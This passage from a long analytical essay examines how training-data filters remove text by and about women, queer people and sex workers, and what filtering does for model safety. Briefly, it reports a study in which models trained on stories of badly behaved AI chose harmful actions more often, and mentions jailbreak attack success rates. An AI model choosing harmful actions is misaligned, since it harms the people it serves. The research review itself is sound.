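The Shutterstock list removed Western women at nearly twice the rate of Western men. The gap might be wider if the list didn't also match the name Dick. The classifiers removed less than 1% of every group, but profanity-check removed Western women at four times the rate of Western men. Perspective's gap means little because it is about five mentions per sample.

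These losses barely change the balance between men and women. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock word list. The OpenWebText quality filter raises women's share to 24.7%, although it also removes a third of all mentions of women. A developer concerned only with women's share of the corpus would therefore have little reason to drop the word list.

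The averages don't show which women the filters remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" was also in the top five only among the removed mentions. Men's most common occupations hardly changed. Much of the gender gap therefore probably comes from pornographic sites that name their performers, and a developer who wants to remove pornography would consider the removal of those pages a success. But a filter triggered by sexual words will also remove some interviews with these women and some news about them, and the audit doesn't separate those from video titles.

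### Why the filters disagree

Two filters may flag different sentences because one is stricter or because they detect different things. Perspective and profanity-check differ mostly in strictness. At the same threshold of 0.8, Perspective flagged 459 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, including 90% of Perspective's. Dolma's classifier flagged a similar number to profanity-check, 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of those sentences. Changing a threshold wouldn't fix that mismatch, because neither tool is just a stricter version of the other.

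Unlike the other filters, the quality filters favored sentences flagged as harmful. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. (The paper's text gives 93.5% where its table gives 90.5%.) The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Developers therefore can't rely on a quality filter to also remove abuse.

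Guard models disagree too, partly because their developers wrote different policies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the June 2026 audit, tested three of them on 257,210 sentences that none of its four filters had flagged. Llama-Guard uses categories from Meta's usage policy, and most of its unsafe verdicts were for possible breaches of intellectual property (35%) or privacy (34%). Toxicity and the way groups are represented accounted for 75% of MD-Judge's verdicts. The verdicts of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were spread more evenly among illegal acts, political sensitivity and sex.

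The paper treats these verdicts as harms that the filters missed. This is slightly unfair, because a list of rude words isn't meant to detect copyright infringement. It also assumes that the guard models were right, but the audit's own human annotators usually disagreed with them.

### A mention is not an author

Stranisci and Hardmeier's method can't detect the loss of most community text. The drag performer who jokes about her wig has no Wikipedia article and may not name anyone who does, so a filter could delete her routine without changing any number in the table. A hostile article about a famous trans actor counts as a mention, just as her own essay would. The audit has no category for sexuality. Stranisci and Hardmeier also acknowledge that their sources cover men and Westerners better than other people, and that pages refer to people in many ways other than by name.

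Counting a group's vocabulary doesn't solve the problem either. Deas and colleagues had people read C4 pages with features of African American English, and the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. The queer slang collected for *SLAyiNG* is closer to community text, although some of it comes from film and television subtitles. Toxicity classifiers scored its terms from African American and Latine communities higher than terms with no particular ethnic association.

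In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected "about" pages from 10.3 million websites and used software to extract what the creators said about themselves, such as their jobs and where they lived. They paired each "about" page with another page from the same site and ran ten filters to see whose pages would be removed. Six filters judged quality and four checked whether a page was in English.

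Subject matter had the strongest influence on which pages the filters removed. The rules DeepMind developed for its Gopher model removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers but only 16% of pages from counsellors. When Lucy and colleagues removed the 10% of pages that looked least like Wikipedia, they lost about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Quality filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious jobs. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

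The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages in a cluster that the software labelled "fashion, women". The label describes a topic rather than who wrote the pages, and many of them were shop listings with little prose, so the figure does not by itself show a heavy loss of women's writing.

*AboutMe* doesn't cover toxicity filters or lists of slurs, and it leaves out race and gender because few "about" pages state them. So it doesn't show how often filters remove text by queer authors. But researchers could use the same method to study people who introduce themselves as drag performers or sex educators, without guessing anyone's identity. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some authors don't want their work in training data. A performer might be happy for a filter to delete her routine, even if the model then learns less about people like her.

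### Transgender and cisgender mentions

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* searched for gender terms, nationality terms and famous names. It used Dolma's classifier, HateBERT, the three guard models and both word lists from the earlier audit. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
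| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The researchers calculated these figures on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the figures are not removal rates for the web. The filter rows show which filter flagged a sentence, but not how likely a sentence was to be flagged at all.

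Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that mention cisgender people and 1,000 that mention transgender people, and the Shutterstock list flags 50 of each. Suppose the other filters flag another 50 of the cisgender sentences and another 15 of the transgender ones. The list then accounts for 50 of the 100 flagged cisgender sentences (50%) and 50 of the 65 flagged transgender ones (77%). These percentages are close to the published figures, even though the list removes 5% of the sentences about each group.

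Hatebase's reversed result is just as uncertain. The paper plausibly attributes it to a lack of trans-related vocabulary on the list. But Hatebase would flag the two groups equally often in the whole corpus if transgender sentences were 1.63 times as likely as cisgender ones to enter the flagged set (5.7 divided by 3.5).

The cisgender figures are also too low for a set in which every sentence had at least one flag. In such a set, the four filters' rates must add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions. The researchers may have used looser thresholds to assemble the set than to calculate the rates, or included some unflagged sentences. Removing the sentences with no flag would raise the Shutterstock list's cisgender rate to at least 62.7%, so the true gap within the flagged set may be about half the published one.

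The guard models were not used to select the sentences, so the gaps in their flag rates are somewhat better evidence. But a set with more sexual vocabulary gives them more to flag. If Llama-Guard had flagged only sentences that the Shutterstock list also matched, and had flagged the same share of those matches in both groups, its 21.5% rate for cisgender mentions would imply 34% for transgender ones. The actual rate is 38.1%, so most of Llama-Guard's gap could come from the mix of sentences, though probably not all of it.

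I would still expect some real difference, since pornographic sites use words for trans people as category names, much as they use "lesbian".

 The researchers could measure it with the data they already have, by calculating rates over the flagged and unflagged sentences together.

The gap between women and men is better supported, because the earlier audit found it among all mentions. In the later audit, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men. Results for non-binary people are mixed. According to the paper's text, all three guard models are more sensitive to them than to men, but its table shows Llama-Guard flagging them about as often as men (18.9% against 19.4%) and MD-Judge flagging them less often (23.8% against 31.3%).

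### The Central American figure

The audit's most extreme result was for Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention the region or its people, Qwen3Guard 98.7%, and Llama-Guard 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

The paper doesn't report how many sentences these percentages represent, but there must be at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them and a single match among fewer than 400 would round to 0.3% or more. The paper also doesn't report the number of pages or websites, which matters more. If a few pornographic or escort sites had repeated a nationality in hundreds of similar advertisements, we would expect rates this close to 100%. The confidence intervals wouldn't reveal this, because they treat every sentence as separate evidence. Until someone counts the sites, the figure is poor evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about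 Central Americans.

### What two students would have kept

The researchers also asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman working as interns, to judge 500 of the sentences. The students decided whether to remove each one and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models had flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a film's characters, including a "baby dyke" and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

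The 88.5% figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be innocent more often than sentences that every system flags. The students also judged single sentences, while a developer may be removing whole pages.

The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. If they removed sentences about equally often, these figures imply that each would have removed about 17%, or 83 sentences, but that they agreed on removing only about 46. The share "kept" therefore depends quite a lot on how one counts split decisions. Even so, both students would have kept most of the sentences, and a more diverse group would have to disagree with them very often to reverse that result.

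### Reasons to keep and reasons to remove

The researchers sorted the students' explanations into categories and paired the ones that concerned the same subject:

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as sexual goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
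| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, and one student objected that people with warts would lose health information. An advertisement for cannabis sweets is on the same subject, but few people would miss it. A filter that could tell medical advice from drug marketing would satisfy both concerns.

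Sex work is a harder case, and it is the only subject for which reasons to remove text outnumber reasons to keep it. One sentence promotes "camgirls", women who perform sexually on webcam, and their use of interactive toys. A student thought keeping it would contribute to the "objectification and sexualization of sex workers". Another sentence advertises "call girls in Hyderabad" as professional and attractive, and a student worried that removing it might leave some sex workers feeling unrepresented. Both sentences sell sexual services and describe the women from someone else's point of view, so it is hard to see a principle that would justify removing the first and keeping the second.

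None of the four filters flagged either sentence, while all three guard models classified both as unsafe. A developer using these filters would keep the advertisements, but would probably lose both by switching to a guard model.

The case for visibility would be stronger for text that sex workers write themselves. An agency's advertisement teaches a model how agencies sell women but very little about how the women describe their work. The example in the audit that comes closest to self-description is an advertisement that begins "I am a young woman of high level", although an agency could have written that too. The students marked it for removal as racial objectification, even though the sentence doesn't mention race.

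## What removal does for safety

A developer who deletes an escort's advertisement or a drag routine from training data presumably expects the model to behave better. Since 2021, researchers have tested this by training models on text filtered to different degrees. Filtering makes a model less toxic immediately after pretraining, but it is much less clear how much of that gain survives post-training or how much comes from removing reclaimed slurs.

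### What would count as a gain

A model trained on filtered text might use fewer slurs unprompted. It might also produce less unwanted sexual text, such as when a child asks for a bedtime story. Or it might show less hostility towards gay people, women and other targets of slurs, which would matter even if its wording was always polite.

Most experiments report a general toxicity score, usually from Perspective, which mixes slurs with swearing, insults and threats. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) comes closest to counting slurs, reporting the number of toxic word stems per thousand tokens of a model's output. That number fell significantly, but the test used toxic prompts, and the researchers had rewritten the toxic training text instead of removing it.

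These experiments don't measure unwanted sexual output separately. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) counts sexually explicit text as toxic output but gives no separate figure for it. A developer who removes pornography so that a chatbot won't produce it unasked is relying on a plausible guess. The evidence on hostility is better, because two teams tested what models write or prefer when a sentence is about a particular group.

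### The first experiments

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, from 2021, tested a filter designed to catch opinions as well as words. The researchers wrote short statements typical of racist and nationalist rhetoric, used a language model to estimate how likely each statement was to follow the opening of each web page, and removed pages where any of the statements was likely. Models with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) got lower maximum toxicity scores from Perspective when trained on this filtered text than when trained on text filtered only with a word list or on unfiltered text. The main experiments did not test whether the models became worse at recognising toxicity.

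Eleven of the researchers' colleagues read a sample of the pages that the method ranked for removal. They judged 9.4% harmful, 5.9% to be counter-speech or discussion of a sensitive subject, and 83% harmless. The method worked less well on statements about sexism or homophobia than on political statements.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on versions of C4 that left out pages Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Each model wrote 25 short passages with no prompt, or 25 continuations of a given prompt. The last three columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

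| Pages removed from C4 | Pages left | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

These figures give the chance that at least one of 25 passages was toxic, which is higher than the chance for a single passage. If every unprompted passage was equally likely to be toxic, 16% means that about 7 passages in 1,000 were toxic, and 4% means fewer than 2 in 1,000. The strictest filter therefore prevented about 5 toxic passages in every 1,000. Every version of the corpus had already been through C4's word list, so this was in addition to any reduction the list had achieved.

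The strictest filter deleted 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the corpus's pages scored 0.5 or more. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. It was also slightly worse at recognising toxicity: a classifier built on its internal representations reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

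Welbl and colleagues got a larger reduction without removing any more training text, by having the unfiltered model write up to four versions of each continuation and using a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. This brought the three rates down to 1%, 5% and 31%, all lower than the strictest corpus filter achieved. A developer who controls the finished product can use this check, but one who publishes a model for others to run can't make them use it.

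### What each filter bought

Longpre and colleagues compared word lists and classifiers directly. They took a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the Shutterstock word list, applied either that list or the Perspective classifier at five thresholds, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the results. The changes below are averages over several tests, relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

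| Filter | Text removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, above 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Perspective, above 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, above 0.7 | 14.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, above 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, above 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Shutterstock word list | 21.4% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Filtering with the word list reduced toxic output by about a quarter. But filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduced it nearly as much while removing a third less text.

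Removing the pages with the highest Perspective scores had no measurable effect. Nearly all the gain came from removing pages with less extreme scores, which are more likely to include text that people would disagree about. Books, for example, scored high for profanity and sexual content. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from another corpus, the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2%. A novel can evidently raise a model's toxicity score without being hateful, and a frank memoir or a drag routine might too.

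The loss in recognising toxicity remained even after the researchers trained every model specifically to detect toxicity. Most of the loss came from two sets of examples designed to fool classifiers. On the harder set, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 with the strictest filter, while on two more ordinary tests it fell by less than two points. This loss matters more to a developer who wants a moderator than to one who wants a writing assistant.

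Longpre and colleagues also gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion. The model trained on unfiltered data produced highly toxic continuations 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% after filtering with the word list and 1.2% after the strictest Perspective filter. This is some evidence that filtering reduces hostility towards groups, although Perspective can miss politely worded contempt.

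Quality filters, by contrast, raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, which fits the earlier finding that some of them favour sentences flagged as harmful. A developer who uses both kinds of filter may therefore lose part of the safety gain.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested for hostility without a toxicity score. They trained small models on about 100 million words and checked how often each model preferred a sentence expressing a stereotype to one contradicting it. Deleting the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers flagged as toxic or hateful significantly reduced this preference. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced it less, so having less text does not fully explain the improvement.

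This is the best evidence here that filtering can benefit the groups concerned, because the classifiers used to select the sentences were not also used to score the models. But the models were too small to test in conversation and had no post-training. The published score also combines many kinds of stereotypes, so it doesn't show whether the model became less prejudiced against gay or trans people.

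### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer plans pretraining and post-training together. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 alone and on C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hateful posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models for each mixture.

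Without any post-training, the results were what a supporter of filtering would expect. The researchers used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups, including sexual minorities, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 10% 4chan text raised the average from 41.4 to 49.5. After post-training, the order reversed:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
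|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to give the better one. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Both worked much better on the model that had read 4chan. On a second set of prompts, taken from web text, preference training brought the scores to 13.0 for the mixed model and 29.7 for the clean one. (On ToxiGen, two methods that tag toxic training text scored lower than preference training on the mixed model.)

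Strong steering damaged the mixed model's ability to predict ordinary text, which makes the score of 2.6 less impressive. Preference training did very little damage. Adding more 4chan text did not always reduce toxicity. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and then rose, and with preference training on ToxiGen prompts it was lowest at 15%.

### Why bad text might help

Li and colleagues think that the extra hate speech gave the model a clearer internal idea of toxicity. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers measure how much concept $i$ overlaps with others by finding its closest neighbour:

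$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. An $E_i$ of 0 means the concept is separate from all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity overlapped by 0.8 with a direction for writing about gay people, moving the model one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from writing about gay people. If the overlap were 0.1, suppressing toxicity would have a much smaller side effect.

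Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training text overlapped heavily with others, but overlapped less as they added examples of it. C4 contains little toxic text, so toxicity could be a rare pattern of this kind.

They then looked for the same effect in the Olmo models by training simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the activity of individual attention heads (small components of the model). The classifiers were, on average, about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text. This difference is small, but that model also had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate, and steering changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

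The researchers also listed the 50 words and word fragments closest to each model's toxicity direction. The C4 model's list included "Gay" and "Sex". The 4chan model's list included neither. It had more words that the researchers considered toxic, such as "stupid", but it also had "Jew" and "Jews". These lists are anecdotal, and the directions came from Jigsaw's labelled comments, which have their own biases. Still, they illustrate the problem with a poorly separated concept, since steering away from a direction near "Gay" could make a model avoid mentioning gay people as well as insults.

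### How far the 4chan result reaches

The experiment used small models and at most 26 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion. The post-training was also weaker than a commercial chatbot's. Preference training lowered the clean model's score by only 2.5 points. A developer with better methods might bring both models' scores close to zero, and then the 4chan text would make little difference. After training on example answers, the gap between the two models was already less than two points.

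The result also concerns hate speech, not community text, so it gives a developer no direct reason to keep the drag routine or the safer-sex guide. But it weakens the usual reason for accepting the loss of those pages, which is the assumption that a chatbot can be safe only if its training corpus contains no slurs.

Li and colleagues suggest that 4chan text also helps a model resist attacks. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests to the mixed model and 46% to the clean one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both. A model released without post-training would just be more toxic if it had been trained on 4chan text.

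*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea partial support. The researchers trained much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, but varied text about AI systems instead of text about people. They then tested how often each model chose a harmful action over a good one for an AI assistant. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%, and adding stories about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. After identical post-training, the model trained with the added stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply.

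In the same paper, some other ways of adding bad examples did lead to worse behaviour that lasted through post-training. Adding good examples worked much better than adding bad ones. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, a model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. If the same were true of text about people, which none of these studies tested, adding affectionate writing by and about gay people might do more for safety than keeping or deleting 4chan.

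The benefit of keeping toxic text in training data probably doesn't extend to text containing dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons gave models lasting protection against misuse. It speculates that toxicity is different because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a related explanation. A model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. A model trained without toxic text can't detect toxicity that way, because the same words also appear in harmless text.

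Neither of the 2026 papers repeats the 4chan experiment on a larger model, so the result remains promising but unconfirmed. Trhlik and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict it, because they tested models only before post-training, a stage at which Li and colleagues also found that toxic text did harm.

### When the filter also grades the model

Most of these experiments use Perspective to judge whether a model has improved, and several also use it to choose what to remove. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool, of which 29 used it to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also used its scores to label datasets, trained classifiers on those labels, and tested the classifiers against Perspective.

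When a developer uses Perspective both to filter training data and to measure the result, Perspective's mistakes are very hard to notice. Suppose a model writes 10,000 passages, of which 60 are hateful and 40 use the f-slur affectionately, and Perspective flags all 100. The developer filters the corpus with Perspective and trains a new model, which writes 50 hateful passages and none that use the slur affectionately. Perspective now flags 50. The developer would report that toxicity had fallen by half, although hateful output had fallen by only a sixth. Of the 50 fewer flags, 40 would come from the model no longer using a reclaimed slur.

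Welbl and colleagues explain in a footnote that they filtered with Perspective, which also scored their models' output, because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". Human raters agreed that filtering had made the models less toxic, so the gain was not just a product of the scoring. But Perspective became less reliable as the filters got stricter. When it rated a passage from the most heavily filtered models as very likely to be toxic, people usually judged the passage harmless. Among passages from the model trained on the most strictly filtered corpus, 30.2% of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

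The human ratings still don't show what happened to reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues did not remind raters that groups reclaim slurs, and say that some raters may not have known this. They also make the familiar argument that a model can't safely use reclaimed slurs because it has no identity. On this view, removing all 50 of the passages lost in the example above was a real safety gain.

That is a reasonable rule for a general chatbot that starts using the f-word unasked. It works less well for a novelist who wants dialogue between two drag queens, and Welbl and colleagues accept that it would be wrong for some applications. The rule also concerns what a model writes. A model might need reclaimed slurs in its training data to understand them, even if post-training teaches it not to use them.

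Other experiments are less circular than these. Longpre and colleagues used a word list that did not come from Perspective and found a 25.6% fall in toxic output. Li and colleagues chose their toxic text by its source, a 4chan board. But both used Perspective to score the results. Using a different scorer doesn't necessarily remove the circularity. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used Detoxify both to pick the toxic examples that guided its filter and to score the resulting models. Even then, removing up to 10% of the training text lowered toxicity by no more than 10%.

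A model's classifier score can also improve because the model says less. *Detoxification for LLM* reports that some detoxified models gave shorter responses to toxic prompts and sometimes produced no text. An empty answer contains no slurs, but it doesn't help a gay teenager who pastes in an abusive message and asks how to reply.

Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because Jigsaw updated Perspective without giving researchers fixed versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a newer version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a standard collection as toxic. Welbl and colleagues' figures from 2021 therefore can't be compared with Li and colleagues' from 2025. Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on published research and ran no experiment of their own, so the size of the error caused by circular testing is unknown.

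### Separating hateful from reclaimed uses

None of these experiments removes hateful and reclaimed uses of a slur separately. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* comes closest, with a human check that counted counter-speech and discussion separately from harmful pages, but it did not train separate models with and without each kind of text.

A suitable experiment would use four versions of one corpus. The first would keep both hateful and reclaimed uses, the second only the hateful ones, the third only the reclaimed ones, and the fourth neither. If $T$ is the rate of hostile output and the label shows what stays in the corpus, the added benefit of removing reclaimed text is

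$$\text{added gain} = T_{\text{reclaimed only}} - T_{\text{neither}}$$

If the safety gain were close to zero, a developer who had already removed the hateful text could keep the rest without making the model less safe.

Sorting the text would be the hard part, because even people from the groups concerned often disagree about single posts. The researchers should therefore vary only pages whose meaning is clear from context and keep doubtful ones in all four corpora. Hateful pages could come from forums like 4chan, and reclaimed uses from queer magazines and performers who had agreed to take part. Reclaimed slurs are rare on the web, so the researchers might need to add examples to see any effect. They should also replace whatever they remove with ordinary text, so that the corpora are the same size and no model does worse just because it was trained on less text.

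Each model should then go through the same post-training, with tests before and after. The tests should separately count unprompted slurs, sexual replies to ordinary requests, and hostile statements about gay and trans people. Gay and trans people should judge the output without knowing which model produced it, because using another toxicity classifier would bring back the circularity.

The experiment could be run with relatively little computing. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 processors, or at most 192 processor-hours. Training each of the four versions three times would take about 2,300 processor-hours, roughly an eighth of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model. A small model might not behave like a commercial one, but a clear result would at least justify a larger test. If removing reclaimed text helped only before post-training, for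 example, a developer might filter it from the training data of a model released without post-training but would have little safety reason to filter it from a chatbot's.

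## What a model loses when community text is missing

The erasure argument concerns what a model fails to learn when filters remove community text. It is a chain of five claims:

1. Filters remove text in which members of a group use slurs or frank language among themselves.
2. The model therefore sees fewer in-group uses.
3. It learns the slur, or the group's name, mainly from outsiders.
4. It then misreads what the group's members write, or describes them wrongly.
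5. People are worse off as a result.

The first claim is well supported because researchers have counted the removed pages and read some of them, but the other four don't automatically follow from it. If the first is true and each of the others is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 41% (0.8⁴).

### How a filter can leave a more hostile mix

Suppose a corpus has 100 pages that use the f-slur, 60 of them hatefully and 40 in its reclaimed sense. (All the numbers here are invented.) A word list removes all 100. A toxicity classifier removes 50% of the hateful pages and 80% of the reclaimed ones, perhaps because hateful writers disguise the slur's spelling and drag performers see no need to.

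| Filter | Hateful pages left | Reclaimed pages left | Hateful share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Word list | 0 | 0 | No pages left |
| Classifier | 30 | 8 | 79% |

The developer could truthfully report that the classifier had halved the number of hateful pages, but the remaining 38 pages would contain nearly four hateful uses of the slur for every reclaimed one. A model trained on those pages would probably write the slur less often, because the slur appeared less often in its training data, but it would probably also be more likely to interpret a user's use of the slur as hateful.

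If a filter removes a share $h$ of the hateful pages and a share $r$ of the reclaimed ones, the ratio of hateful pages ($H$) to reclaimed pages ($R$) becomes

$$\frac{H(1-h)}{R(1-r)}$$

In the example, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.75. The mix becomes more hostile whenever $r$ is larger than $h$, even if the filter removes a lot of hate.

Real classifiers often do better than this. In the *SLAyiNG* test described earlier, all four classifiers flagged a larger share of the harmful sentences than of the harmless ones. At HateBERT's rates, about 12 hateful and 28 reclaimed pages would remain, so the hateful share would fall from 60% to 30%. At the Dolma classifier's rates, it would fall only to 53%. But that test covered queer slang in general, and slurs are harder to classify. In Chance and Chang's test, WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur and almost every derogatory one, so the few posts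 it didn't flag were all derogatory.

The word list removes every page from which the model could learn the slur, but it keeps hostile pages that don't use the word. Suppose the corpus has another 100 pages about gay men that don't use the slur. If 50 of these are hostile, the list lowers the hostile share of all pages about gay men from 55% to 50%. If 70 are hostile, the list raises that share from 65% to 70%. A word list can therefore improve or worsen a model's overall picture of a group, depending on the text that remains.

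### Changing the text and retraining the model

Good causal evidence shows that the words around a term affect how a model treats it, although this evidence comes from professions, not slurs. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) took saved copies of partly trained Olmo 2 models, edited the text that came next in training, and retrained the models on it. In documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession, the researchers swapped the pronouns, so that "he" became "she" in a document about a developer. The retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun referred to. Since the researchers changed only the pronouns, the edit must have caused the improvement.

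The same paper supports a common reply to the erasure argument, that a large model can learn a term from whatever text survives. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model had learned during a particular stretch of training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, they replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both terms, in this case Paris and France. The models did worse on these facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17% to 44% of all documents.

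*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained further on Persian text. On one set of hard questions, accuracy was 30.1% when the researchers removed sentences in which the two parts of a fact appeared together. It fell to 24.4%, about the same as an English base model's 24.1%, when they removed every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference, so the drop came from losing the evidence for the facts.

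Filtering with a classifier that misses some reclaimed uses is like the partial removal in these experiments, and a model may well learn the term anyway. Filtering with a word list is closer to the total removal, but a developer who adds books or a second web corpus may put the term back.

A model can learn the capital of France from any text that mentions it, but it can't learn how drag performers greet each other from a page that uses the f-slur only as an insult. A model could learn from an encyclopedia article that some gay men use the word affectionately and still fail to recognise this reclaimed use in a joke.

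### Filtered models and text about minorities

Welbl and colleagues tested the effect of corpus filtering more directly. They compared how well their filtered and unfiltered models predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups. They measured this by loss, which is a model's average surprise at each token of a text:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A higher loss means worse prediction.

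Filtering raised the loss for every group, but it rose more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans. It rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text better than text about European Americans (a loss of 3.46 against 3.68). The increase was also larger for text in African American English.

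This is causal evidence that toxicity filtering can make a model worse at predicting text about minorities. It doesn't cover sexuality or reclaimed slurs, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on a corpus with the same number of pages removed at random. The strictest filter removed most of the pages, so some of the damage could have come from having less text.

Loss can also barely rise when the damage is serious, as Welbl and colleagues show with a calculation about filtering a model's output. If the filter accepts each text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can't rise by more than $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$. Suppose a filter throws away 99 of every 100 texts about gay men. The loss on a 500-token text would rise by a tiny amount, at most about 0.009 per token, even though the system would hardly ever write about gay men.

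*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification made models disproportionately worse at predicting text containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim". The paper attributes this to toxicity datasets in which such words often appear in examples labelled toxic. But it studied techniques that steer a model away from toxic output, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of deleting pages from training data.

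For queer slang, the evidence on corpus filters is still only the correlation in *SLAyiNG*, which points away from toxicity filters.

### What models know about queer slang

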